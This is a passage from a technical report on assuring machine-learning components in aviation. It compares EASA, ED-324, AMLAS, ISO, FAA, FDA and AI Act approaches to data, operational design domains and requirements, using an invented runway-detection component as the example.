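On 10 November 2025 EASA took the first formal step towards rules with NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment. The agency's terms of reference base the work on the second issue of the concept paper and set out three tasks: creating a general framework, developing the methods and guidance for meeting it, and changing the rules of individual aviation domains. The notice contains detailed specifications on trustworthiness, which EASA presents as a response to the EU's AI Act. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative, hybrid and knowledge-based AI for later, according to *EASA's first regulatory proposal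 on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, Avionics and Testing Innovations' reprint of the agency's announcement.

The consultation was meant to last three months. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. EASA also planned a second proposal for 2026, which would incorporate the general framework into the rules for each domain, but had not released it by September. Until EASA adopts final texts, both proposals remain statements of what it intends to require.

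In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which includes systems built on knowledge bases) and Level 3 systems (which may operate with no person present). According to the anonymous essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA also brings large language models into scope and would allow ready-made ones after careful evaluation and under strict limits on criticality. That would be a large change for data management, because an applicant who buys a language model usually can't inspect its training data. The essay also describes a possible one-level reduction in assurance for systems that make operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures.

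### The industry standard, ED-324

Manufacturers and authorities are writing a counterpart to DO-178C for machine learning, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The joint committee dates from 2019 and aimed to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The committee put a draft out for comment in August and September 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025).

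ED-324 missed the June date. EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and shows a meeting on 7 December. Companion reports with use cases and supporting information have a target of June 2027. Once ED-324 is published, EASA and the FAA would each still have to recognise it as a means of compliance.

The draft covers supervised learning in models that do not change in service, up to assurance level C. This scope closely matches the limits EASA set for supervised learning. The runway component would fall within it, but a general-purpose language model would not, because its makers usually train it first to predict text and then by reinforcement. The committee is only now preparing a report on how reinforcement learning departs from the draft.

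### An argument about the data

The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS), which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published in 2021, sets out a process for producing an assurance case. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence under each claim, that a component is acceptably safe in a stated context. AMLAS has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and deployment.

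The steps in AMLAS resemble those in EASA's W. At the end of each step, EASA's scheme requires developers to show that they have met an objective, and AMLAS also requires them to explain why their evidence supports the claim. In the AMLAS data stage, they write requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the data, then justify those requirements in a separate report. For the runway component, they would have to argue why images from, say, forty airports are enough to support a claim about all the airports the airline serves. A reviewer can challenge that argument, for example by pointing out that none of the forty has a sloping runway.

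AMLAS also keeps the data for final verification away from the development team, much as EASA protects the test set. It has no legal force of its own, and it focuses on supervised learning that ends before the component enters service, so it largely does not cover generative models. Its weakness is that an assurance case can be persuasive but wrong, and the quality of the case depends heavily on who reviews it. A checklist at least makes every applicant address the same points.

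### Road vehicles

Carmakers have two documents that go beyond ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions and assumes complete requirements, an assumption that is hard to meet for perception. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned. It lists insufficient specification and insufficient performance as possible causes. Uber's failure to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk is an example of insufficient specification.

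ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers test the known hazardous ones and change the design until the risk is acceptable. They also search for unknown ones through simulation and long test drives. Because developers start with an incomplete list of situations, they must show that what remains undiscovered is small enough.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies this thinking to AI in road vehicles and defines a separate life cycle for data sets. Developers begin with a safety analysis of what could be wrong with the data and how the vehicle might behave as a result. For example, if the images include few small children, the car may fail to brake for one. The developers turn the findings into requirements, then build, verify, validate and maintain the data set. EASA's W-shaped process covers most of the same ground, but ISO/PAS 8800 is more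 explicit about analysing how a flaw in the data could lead to an accident.

Both documents are voluntary. ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", which ISO issues quickly and must later convert into a full standard or withdraw. Neither document excludes generative models by name, but a developer who wanted to use such a model for driving would have to provide the same argument about its data. That would be hard for a model trained on much of the internet.

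### Guidance in the United States

The FAA has published less than EASA about data. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles and plans, and distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. The agency expects existing methods to apply more fully to learned systems and plans to start with low-risk uses. The roadmap doesn't contain a process like the W or a list of data properties, and the FAA settles the details project by project. ARP6983 could fill much of this gap if the agency accepts it.

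Approval of AI is further along in medicine, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised well over a thousand devices that use it. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, the FDA asks manufacturers to explain where their data came from, how the data were cleaned and labelled, and how the patients in the data compare with the people the device is intended for. It also asks for test data independent of the training data, preferably from other hospitals, and for separate results for different groups of patients.

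The FDA pays particular attention to the reference standard, which is the method that produces the correct answer for each test case. For an eye-disease detector, this might be the majority view of three specialists. The specialists' judgements then specify part of the intended behaviour, because the detector counts as correct when its output matches theirs. The FDA's guidance is not binding and does not exclude generative models, but an FDA advisory committee examined these models separately in November 2024 because their open-ended output is hard to evaluate. Manufacturers can also agree with the FDA in advance on some later changes to a model.

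### Article 10 of the AI Act

The AI Act is the only one of these texts that makes data management a legal duty in itself. Article 10 applies to high-risk systems trained on data. The training, validation and test sets must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Providers must document where the data came from, how they prepared them and what assumptions they made. They must also check the data for harmful bias and gaps.

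Article 10 does not apply directly to aeroplanes or to most road vehicles. These have their own rules, and lawmakers must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they next revise them. Article 108 sets this obligation for aviation and is the reason for NPA 2025-07. In slides from November 2025, EASA compared the Act's wording on bias with its own objectives to decide which objectives it could keep. The two do not match fully, because the Act covers discrimination and fundamental rights as well as safety, and discrimination is unlikely to be a concern for a component such as a runway detector.

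The EU has also postponed these duties. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported in June that the Council had given final approval to a package of amendments. The duties will now apply from December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2028 for those built into regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies are still working on them, including one on the quality and governance of data sets. Once the EU recognises such a standard, a provider who follows it can presume that the system complies. Until then, each provider has to decide what "sufficiently representative" means.

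The Act covers generative models in a separate chapter, which requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, among other things. If a company builds such a model into a high-risk system, Article 10 can also apply.

### The frameworks side by side

| Framework | Who owns the description of behaviour | Evidence about data | Numerical threshold | Techniques excluded |
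|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, concept paper, second issue | The applicant, with EASA's agreement | Quality requirements, checks at each stage, an independent check at the end | None for data; the applicant sets acceptable results | Reinforcement learning, learning in service, levels A and B |
| NPA 2025-07 | The applicant, with EASA's agreement | Follows the concept paper | None for data | Generative, hybrid and knowledge-based AI, for now |
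| ED-324 / ARP6983 (draft) | The applicant | Data requirements and proof that the data meet them | None; it is a process standard | Everything except fixed, supervised models up to level C |
| AMLAS | Safety engineers and developers together | An argument that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | None; the developers justify their own | Little guidance beyond supervised learning |
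| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | The vehicle manufacturer | A safety analysis of the data set, then verification and maintenance | The manufacturer sets a target for remaining risk | None by name |
| FAA roadmap | The applicant | Not yet specified | None | None, but fixed models come first |
| FDA draft guidance | The manufacturer, with clinicians who supply the correct answers | Origin, labelling, match with patients, independent test data | None in general; sometimes one for a particular device | None by name |
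| AI Act, Article 10 | The provider | Records of origin and preparation, a search for bias and gaps | None | None by name |

The company seeking approval writes the description in every row. This is normal in certification, but for a learned component the company also collects the data that complete the description, and usually the data that test it, so one blind spot can affect all three. If nobody on the runway team thinks of runways with a displaced threshold, where landing must begin some way along the tarmac, the requirements, the training images and the test images will probably all omit them. Independent review is the main defence, and it works best if the reviewers come from outside the company.

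### How much is enough

None of these frameworks states a general figure for how complete or representative data must be. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) criticises EASA for setting objectives without guidance on the tools and methods for meeting them. One EASA objective calls for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which are limits on how much worse a model may do in service than in development. In the document that sets this objective, EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose to use for neural networks unless the developers have an unreasonable amount of training data.

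EASA's reply is that acceptable levels "generally depend on the use case" and that the applicant should define them. Some arithmetic for the runway component shows why. Suppose the camera takes ten images a second during a three-minute approach, which makes 1,800 images, and suppose the safety assessment allows one misleading display in 100,000 approaches. If a single wrong image is enough to mislead the crew, the component may be wrong only once in 180 million images. Now suppose the display changes only after ten successive images agree. If errors in successive images were independent, the component could be wrong in about 15% of them and still meet the target:

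1,800 × 0.15¹⁰ ≈ 0.00001

Errors on successive images aren't independent, because glare that spoils one image will probably spoil the next. The true limit therefore lies somewhere between the limit for independent errors and the limit for fully dependent ones. A regulator couldn't choose it without knowing the design of the display, the behaviour of glare and the other instruments in the cockpit.

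The reply is convincing about accuracy figures but less so about the data. DO-178C doesn't set a failure rate for software either, but it does define when developers may stop testing. At level C, for example, they may stop once the tests have reached every statement in the program. This rule depends on the assurance level, not on what the software is for. Developers of a learned component have no equivalent rule, because "every relevant part of the operating conditions" can mean a hundred combinations or a hundred million, depending on how finely they divide the conditions.

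EASA has tried to narrow the gap through research. It managed MLEAP, a two-year project by Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, the project aimed to identify concrete means of compliance. EASA concluded from the results, in the concept paper, that developers must judge the completeness of data case by case, using several methods and a good deal of expert opinion. Two experts could therefore disagree about whether the same set of images is complete.

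Medicine offers a partial solution, because a regulator and a manufacturer can set a numerical performance target for one well-defined use. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor's interpretation, in 900 patients at ten primary-care sites in the United States. Before the trial, they set minimum targets of 85% for sensitivity, the share of diseased patients the system catches, and 82.5% for specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. The system reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, and the FDA authorised it. Aviation authorities could publish similar targets for runway detection after a few applicants have been through certification, and EASA's planned domain-specific rules would be a natural place for them. Such targets would still apply only to patients or runway approaches like those tested.

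## Defining the conditions in which the component must work

An accuracy target means little until the applicant has stated which approaches it covers. EASA asks for this at three levels of detail. A concept of operations describes how people will use the system. An operational domain lists the conditions in which the whole system must work. An operational design domain lists the conditions for the learned component, in enough detail for the data team to know which images to collect.

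### From scenarios to ranges

Under objective CO-04, the applicant writes the concept of operations and defines the operational domain as part of it. The applicant identifies the users, divides the tasks between them and the system, and describes scenarios step by step, including some in which the system performs badly. In one scenario for the runway system, the crew might select a runway, compare the guidance with the view through the windscreen, and follow the guidance until they are about 300 metres from the runway. In another, the guidance might disappear halfway down. The engineers combine the distances, light and weather from these scenarios into the operational domain. EASA considers the way aviation engineers usually record operating conditions too informal for systems that learn from data.

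Objective DA-03 requires the applicant to define the parameters of the component's operational design domain and trace them to the corresponding parameters of the operational domain "when applicable". Some parameters have no counterpart in the operational domain. For example, vibration can blur the image, and haze can leave too little contrast for the camera. Both affect the network, but a pilot would not describe landing conditions in pixels of blur.

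Carmakers use "operational design domain" for the conditions in which the whole vehicle must work. EASA calls these conditions the operational domain. An aviation engineer who borrows a carmaker's list therefore has to add the parameters that matter only to the component.

### Parameters for the runway component

EASA uses a real system similar to the invented one as an example. It is a visual landing aid that the Swiss company Daedalean developed for small aircraft in daylight and good visibility. The main parameters are altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather, plus brightness and contrast for the camera. EASA gives no ranges in the example, so all the numbers in this table are invented.

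| Parameter | Unit | Whole system | Learned component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | metres | 300 to 9,000 | 300 to 9,000 |
| Glide angle | degrees | 2.5 to 3.5 | 2.0 to 4.5 |
| Lateral offset from the centreline | metres | Up to 560 either side, depending on distance | Same |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | degrees | −5 to +10 | −5 to +10 |
| Bank | degrees | −15 to +15 | −15 to +15 |
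| Height of the sun above the horizon | degrees | −6 to 90 | −3 to 90 |
| Visibility | kilometres | At least 10 | At least 10 |
| Rain and snow | in words | None, or light rain | None, or light rain |
| Runway type | in words | Paved and painted; dry, wet or snow-covered | Same |
| Blur from vibration | pixels | No counterpart | Up to 2 |
| Contrast between runway and surroundings | per cent | No counterpart | At least 10 |

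Height above the ground needs no row because distance and glide angle determine it.

Separate ranges allow every value in one row to occur with every value in the others, which is often wrong. EASA therefore lets the range of one parameter depend on the value of another. For the runway component, the permitted lateral offset could shrink as the aeroplane gets closer:

|offset| ≤ 20 m + 0.06 × distance

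The rule allows 560 metres on either side when the aeroplane is 9,000 metres from the runway, but only 38 metres when it is 300 metres away. Without the rule, the table would include an aeroplane 300 metres short of the runway and 560 metres to one side, where no sensible crew would continue the landing. The data team would have to obtain images from there or explain why it had none. The rule removes nearly half the horizontal area that the two ranges would otherwise cover.

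### Narrower and wider ranges

In the table, the system must work until the sun is six degrees below the horizon, but the component only has to work until the sun is three degrees below. The developers might choose the narrower range after finding that accuracy drops in deeper twilight. EASA permits this narrowing because it limits the design to conditions in which the model meets its requirements.

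The system designer then has to deal with the conditions in between, which last for roughly twenty minutes each morning and evening at European latitudes. The system could switch to a radio landing aid, or remove the guidance and tell the crew why. If neither is acceptable, the designer has to narrow the operational domain as well and put the limit in the flight manual. A limit on the sun's height is easy to enforce because the aeroplane's computer can calculate it from the date, time and position. A limit on rain would be much harder because aeroplanes don't carry rain gauges. Before accepting a narrower range, the designer should ask how the system or the crew will know that the aeroplane has left it.

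As an exception, EASA allows one or a few of the component's ranges to extend beyond the system's if that improves the model's performance. Here the developers train on glide angles from 2.0 to 4.5 degrees, although the system only needs 2.5 to 3.5, so that approaches at either end of the system's range are not at the edge of the training data.

The extra range requires more images and doesn't permit anyone to fly steeper approaches with the system. Nobody has assessed the display or the crew's procedures at 4.5 degrees, so the system designer still has to keep the guidance within the narrower limits. The developers should also report accuracy separately for the range in which the system will operate. Otherwise, good results at angles nobody flies could mask poor results at angles crews use every day.

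### Conditions without a number

EASA accepts that developers can define some parameters only in words, particularly for images, and gives weather and the period of the year as examples. These descriptions need a rule that two people would apply in the same way. For example, labellers might disagree about whether a runway is "snow-covered" if a plough has cleared it down the middle. The runway team could call a runway snow-covered when snow hides more than a quarter of its painted markings. This threshold is arbitrary, but a reviewer can check it.

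Other conditions are given as quantities that the camera doesn't measure, such as distance. Werner and colleagues call for developers to express such conditions in terms of the component's input. Suppose the camera's image is 2,000 pixels wide and covers 40 degrees. A runway 45 metres wide then takes up about 430 pixels at a distance of 300 metres, but only 14 at 9,000 metres. A two-pixel labelling error is trivial in the first image but serious in the second, and the distances in metres don't show this.

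### How experts draw up the list

*Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (Werner, 2025) treats the concept of operations and the two domains as central to learning assurance. In 2026, Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) published a step-by-step method. They first examine each scenario in the concept of operations for anything that could affect the system. They then consult standards and specialists, adjust the scenarios accordingly, and decide which functions the learned component will perform. They derive the component's own domain only after these steps.

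Much of the format comes from road vehicles. The British specification PAS 1883 (2020) and the international standard ISO 34503 (2023) provide taxonomies, or ordered lists, of conditions for these vehicles. The taxonomies have three main groups: scenery, which stays in place; the environment, such as weather; and dynamic elements, which include other traffic and the vehicle itself. Each row of the table marks a condition as included or excluded. In an excluded condition, people must not use the system, or the system must switch off.

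For the component, Werner and colleagues add a group for influences from the rest of the system, which would include image blur. They also add columns for the sensor and for the distribution of values expected in service. The distribution matters because the data team can't tell from a range of sun heights whether one in five approaches or one in five hundred takes place at dusk.

They tried the method on an experimental collision-avoidance system in which neural networks replace large tables of advice. Their description of the operational domain had 37 rows. For the network that advises pilots to climb or descend, they left out absolute altitude, because only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft matters. They calculated the range of that difference from the fastest vertical speed and the longest warning time. For example, two aeroplanes approaching each other vertically at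 5,000 feet a minute each can be about 6,700 feet apart 40 seconds before they meet.

Werner and colleagues report that their method produced more detail than earlier descriptions of the same use, but a more detailed description isn't necessarily more accurate. Their operational domain includes airspeeds from 0 to 600 knots and altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, with no dependency specified between them. Taken literally, it includes an aeroplane standing still at 66,000 feet. This would do little harm in practice, but it shows how easily experts can get each range right and miss the relation between them.

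Engineers who work on automated driving usually build the operational design domain from scenarios. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla, Pai and Escorihuela, 2023) starts from the data instead. It proposes dimensions for describing each parameter and sorts the data that a component may receive into categories.

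EASA expects similar sorting during training. Developers have to separate ordinary data from corner cases, in which several parameters are extreme at once, and identify any corner cases that can't occur. They also look for outliers, which fall outside the ranges, and inliers, which fall inside them but are wrong. For example, a recorded sun height of 70 degrees over Oslo falls within the runway table's range, but the sun there never rises above 54 degrees, so the record must contain an error.

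### Deriving the domain from records

Dependencies between parameters are hard to write down when they result from something as complicated as the weather. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), also at DLR, reverse the usual order in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* by calculating the domain from records of past operation.

Their method treats each record as a point in a space with one axis per parameter. It first sets some records aside and merges any others that the sensors could not have told apart. Each remaining point, called an anchor, then gets a score that is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance:

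αᵢ(*x*) = exp( −½ · Σₖ (*xₖ* − *xᵢₖ*)² / *wᵢₖ*² )

Here *x* is the condition in question, *xᵢ* is the anchor, *k* runs over the parameters, and *wᵢₖ* sets how quickly the score falls. Anchors with close neighbours get a large *w*, so that their scores bridge the gaps between them. An isolated anchor gets a small one and supports only conditions very close to it. The method combines the scores into one:

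α(*x*) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − αᵢ(*x*))

If two anchors give a condition scores of 0.6 and 0.5, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A condition belongs to the domain if its combined score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the developers decide what share of genuine operating conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake, say 10%, and the method calculates the matching value from the records it set aside. If the developers also have examples of conditions that must stay outside, the method narrows the nearby anchors' influence until every such example scores below a fixed limit.

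Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial domains whose true shape they knew. They compared it with the convex hull, the tightest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the points. They scored each by overlap, the area shared by the true and calculated domains divided by the area that either covers. With 1,000 anchors and a fixed threshold of 0.5, the method scored 0.86 on a domain made of two separate discs, against 0.49 for the hull, and 0.78 against 0.34 on a banana shape. On a ring, the method scored 0.89 and the hull 0.90. The hull filled in the hole, but this barely lowered its score because the hole was only a sixteenth of the disc. In a real system, the hole could be the one dangerous combination of conditions.

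The method did worse with more parameters. On a five-dimensional domain with the same threshold and default settings, the overlap was below 0.03 because the calculated domain spread far beyond the true one. Setting the threshold from held-out records largely fixed this, and the method then rejected more than 93% of conditions outside the domain in each case tested that way, including the five-dimensional one. Several standard statistical methods ranked conditions slightly better, and Christensen and colleagues don't claim to beat them at ranking. Their method is useful to an auditor because the same records always give the same domain, whatever order they arrive in.

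They then applied the method to the vertical and horizontal parts of a collision-avoidance system, using 622,110 and 385,925 anchors respectively and a million test conditions for each part. More than 99% of the conditions that the method placed inside the domain belonged there. However, with a 10% allowance for mistaken exclusions, it identified only 59% of the test conditions that belonged to the vertical domain and 46% of those that belonged to the horizontal one, because the records did not cover the rest.

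In a separate test, the team removed all the vertical records in which the aircraft were within 300 feet of each other in altitude and eight seconds or less from their closest approach. The convex hull still included 55% of conditions from that region, while the new method included 4%. When the team supplied examples from the region as conditions to exclude, the new method's figure fell to 0.55%.

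These errors are mostly on the cautious side, which suits a safety case. But the true domain in both parts of the collision-avoidance test was a set of ranges with no dependencies between them, which an engineer could have written in a few lines. Apart from the artificial shapes and the removed region, there is no evidence yet that the method can recover the complicated relations it was designed for.

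### What the parameters leave out

The runway table has no row for the direction the aeroplane is pointing. In a 25-knot crosswind, an aeroplane approaching at 100 knots must turn its nose more than 14 degrees into the wind to stay on the centreline. The runway then appears well to one side of the image. If the developers collected their training images on calm days, they may have none with the runway in that position.

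In the table format from road vehicles, any condition without a row is assumed to have no effect on the system. Werner and colleagues insist that developers check this assumption, but it is hard to check a condition that nobody has thought of. Calculating the domain from records doesn't help either, because the records contain only the parameters that somebody chose to measure. The component's mistakes may be a better guide to missing conditions. In the Daedalean example, EASA describes using the model's behaviour to check that the team had identified the operating conditions correctly. If the runway component's errors cluster on windy days, someone will probably realise that the table needs a row for wind.

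Adding rows can't solve the whole problem. Two images can have identical values for all eleven parameters even though one airport has a pale road beside the runway and the other has a field. Werner and colleagues recommend listing what appears in the images and sorting it by its role in the task. For the runway, the painted edges are necessary, approach lights are helpful, crops in a field are irrelevant, and the road is likely to cause false detections. This gives the data team more to look for, but the researchers concede that developers don't know which patterns a deep network will use. The component therefore also needs a way to recognise unfamiliar images in service, even when every listed parameter is within its range.

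Deriving the domain from data raises a different difficulty, because EASA intends the operational design domain to govern which data developers select and collect. If they calculate the domain from the training images, the images will always appear to cover it. A team with no pictures of snow would get a domain without snow and could then report that its data were complete. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their domain shows where records are plentiful rather than where operation is safe, so it includes dangerous conditions that appear in the records and leaves out acceptable ones that don't. They present it as one piece of evidence to use alongside expert knowledge.

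The team can avoid this circularity if the records come from another source. An airline's flight recorders could show how distance, offset and bank vary together over thousands of approaches, and the runway team could then collect images to match. The team could also investigate any disagreement between the domain derived from the recorder data and the experts' table.

Even a domain written by experts can become circular if developers adjust it to suit the model. EASA suggests that developers might stop refining the domain once the model meets some of its performance requirements. A team could exploit this by removing twilight, then rain, then distant runways, until a mediocre model passes. Tracing the component's ranges back to the system's is the best protection, because every removal leaves a gap that the system designer has to accept or fill.

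### Expert review under DA-07

For now, EASA relies on people to judge whether the domain is right. Objective DA-07 requires the applicant to validate the domain along with the component's other requirements. EASA suggests a review by specialists, some who know the system the component will fit into and some who know how to develop the component. They check that the parameters, ranges and dependencies are correct and complete, including those defined in words. They also check that the two domains agree with each other and with what the component has to do.

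A pilot reviewing the runway table would probably ask about crosswinds within minutes, and a camera engineer might ask about insects on the lens. Werner and colleagues would also have the reviewers compare the table with relevant standards and with data sets the developers didn't use to draw it up. That seems wise, since new images may contain conditions that nobody has mentioned.

The objective has no test for completeness, so reviewers stop when they run out of questions, and a different group might have asked more. EASA expects industry standards to supply the parameters eventually, which would at least give every review the same starting list. According to the comparison by Christensen and colleagues, DA-03 and DA-07 both have direct counterparts in EASA's proposed third issue of the concept paper, with the same numbers and only a prefix added.

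## Stating what the component must do

An operational design domain defines the conditions in which the learned component has to work, but it doesn't specify what the component must do in them. Under objective DA-02, EASA expects the applicant to write at least six kinds of requirement for the component, based on the system requirements that apply to it. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of requirement | Example for the runway component |
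|---|---|
| Safety, including performance, reliability and resilience | Mislead the crew in no more than one approach in 100,000 |
| Information security | Refuse to load a model file without a valid signature |
| Functional | Output four corner positions and a flag for each image |
| Operational | Recognise and record images from outside the operational design domain |
| Interface | Deliver each result within 100 milliseconds in an agreed format |
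| Other, such as scalability | Accept images from a second camera |

Most of these rows would be familiar to an avionics engineer. The operational row is newer, because conventional software seldom has to detect input unlike anything its developers planned for. The safety row is the hardest to write, since it has to state how wrong an answer may be, how often, and on which images.

### From a failure budget to a detection requirement

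The usual safety requirement limits how often the component may be wrong, and the limit should come from the hazard. Suppose the safety engineers class misleading runway guidance as a major failure condition, which may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. If flights last two hours on average and end in one approach each, the limit is two misleading displays in 100,000 approaches. The engineers allocate half of this to the camera, the computer and the display, which can also produce false guidance. The other half leaves the learned component a limit of one misleading display in 100,000 approaches.

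Next, the engineers have to work out which component errors would mislead the crew. The display described earlier changes only after ten successive images agree, so the hazard is that the component puts the runway in the same wrong place ten times in a row. The share of images it can be allowed to get wrong therefore depends on how long its errors persist.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the share of images that are wrong, and let *r* be the chance that an image is wrong when the one before it was. A run of errors begins when a wrong image follows a right one, which happens in a share *p*(1 − *r*) of images. The next nine images are then all wrong with probability *r*⁹. In an approach of 1,800 images, the expected number of runs that reach ten is about

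1,800 · *p* · (1 − *r*) · *r*⁹

Setting this equal to 0.00001 gives the largest *p* that the budget allows.

| Chance that the next image is also wrong | Share of images that may be wrong |
|---|---|
| No higher than for any other image | 15% |
| 50% | 1 in 180,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 7 million |
| 99% | 1 in 1.6 million |

If an error has a 90% chance of continuing into the next image, the limit on the error rate per image must be about a million times stricter than if errors were independent. At 99% the limit loosens again, because errors then come in runs of about a hundred images, so the same number of wrong images affects fewer approaches. An error rate per image is therefore a poor basis for the requirement, which would be better stated per approach: within the operational design domain, the component shall mark the same wrong runway position as valid in ten successive images in no more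 than one approach in 100,000.

The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that also spans several images. The component receives an image every 0.2 seconds and must correctly classify at least half of the images it receives in one second.

A component that never reported a runway would meet the runway team's requirement, so the team needs another one for missed runways. It might require the component to find a visible runway in at least one of any ten successive images, in 999 approaches out of 1,000. Tightening either requirement makes the other harder to meet, because a component that reports a runway only when its confidence is high misleads the crew less often but also leaves them without guidance more often. Developers can check both requirements by running the component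 on recorded approaches, though checking a limit of one in 100,000 takes a very large number of them.

### Performance and robustness

In AMLAS, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) ask for requirements on both performance and robustness. Performance is a measured score, such as accuracy or average error. Robustness is the ability to keep performing when inputs differ somewhat from the training data, for example because a road has flooded or a sensor is failing.

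In one example, a car is 50 metres from a crossing, and its detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. The detector draws boxes around people, so the engineers define "correct position" as a box no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian. The performance requirements are that the component must place the relevant feature within five pixels of its true position and detect whether anyone is present with an accuracy of at least 0.93. The robustness requirements extend these requirements to a defined range of lighting and to people in any pose.

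These requirements are much easier to test than the original sentence, but they have gaps. A detector that draws no boxes satisfies the 10% rule, which applies only to the boxes it produces. The accuracy requirement should rule out such a detector, but if 93% of the test images show an empty crossing, a detector that always reports nobody scores 0.93. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure. They also point out that some errors are more dangerous than others, such as reading a 40 mph sign as 70 rather than as 30. Separate limits for missed people and false alarms would prevent a detector that always reports nobody from passing.

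A fixed limit in pixels would not suit the runway component either. With the camera described earlier, five pixels correspond to about half a metre at a distance of 300 metres, but to 16 metres at 9,000 metres. The team would have to vary the limit with distance or state it in metres.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, say that once engineers replace the claim that a component is safe with the claim that it meets a list of requirements, they need a separate argument that the list is well defined, complete and valid. Engineers can easily skip this step. Hawkins and colleagues suggest expert review and simulation for it. In simulation, engineers build a system that meets the requirements and see what happens in chosen scenarios. Before training a model, the runway team could expose pilots in a simulator to the worst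 errors its requirements permit and see whether anyone lines up with the taxiway.

Researchers who want a mathematical definition often use local robustness. In the version that Delseny and colleagues give, a network is robust if any two inputs no further apart than a small distance *δ* receive the same label:

if ‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ *δ*, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′)

Verification software can sometimes prove that this condition holds for individual images. But it cannot hold for all possible images, because a chain of small changes connects any image to any other, so the network would have to give them all the same label. Agogino and colleagues therefore exempt inputs on the boundary between two answers. In practice, *δ* is also so small that people can hardly see the change, so the condition does not cover obvious changes such as rain on a lens.

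### Requirements tied to human sight

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, base how large an image change the component must withstand on how such changes affect people. If a change does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the component's either.

They first defined a measure of visual change, Δ, to put different kinds of change on a common scale. Δ is 0 if people cannot see the change or if the change improves the picture. Otherwise it is 1 minus a standard image-quality score that equals 1 when the changed picture is as good as the original. They then used a checklist of hazards in computer vision to choose eight kinds of change, including frost, blur, noise and altered contrast.

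About 2,000 people, recruited online, looked at pictures for a fifth of a second each and decided whether each one showed a car. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. For each kind of change, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures, and five people judged each picture, making 80,000 judgements in all. The researchers grouped the results by Δ and used a statistical test to find the value at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. This value was 0.84 for frost, 0.98 for blur and 0.48 for random colour changes.

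One requirement is that, for all changes up to these limits, the component must be at least as accurate as it is on the original pictures. Another compares the component's answers before and after the change, so it needs no correct labels. The limit for this second requirement is the point at which people begin to change their answers. For changes in contrast, that point was 0.28, well below the 0.77 at which their accuracy fell.

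Hu and colleagues tested 13 trained image classifiers and found weaknesses that existing methods had missed. One worked example shows how strict the test is. When they added noise to pictures within the human limit, the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell by an estimated 0.45 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.61. To pass with 95% confidence, the upper limit for the fall had to be zero or less:

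0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61 ≈ 1.45

ResNet-50 therefore failed, although the estimated fall was smaller than its uncertainty. A classifier with no measured fall would fail too, because the uncertainty alone would push the upper limit above zero. An authority that adopted this test would probably want to allow a small margin.

The accuracy requirement also compares the component's accuracy on altered pictures only with its own accuracy on the originals. In a small illustration in the paper, ResNet-50 passes because it correctly labels a third of the original pictures and a third of the brightened ones. An applicant would still need an ordinary performance requirement to rule out a component that is equally inaccurate in all conditions.

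The limits can be reused for similar pictures, since random subsets of the experiment gave the same curves, but not for different kinds of picture. For the tiny images in another collection, the limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84. The runway team would have to run its own experiment, preferably with pilots, and decide whether people who see a picture for a fifth of a second can fairly be compared with a crew that watches the runway for minutes. The method also sets no requirements for conditions where people cannot see, which is where a pilot might most want help from a camera.

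### Conditions that every answer must meet

Engineers can often say that some answers must be wrong even when they cannot say which answer is right. Salay and Czarnecki call such statements partial specifications and would require developers to write the strongest ones they can.

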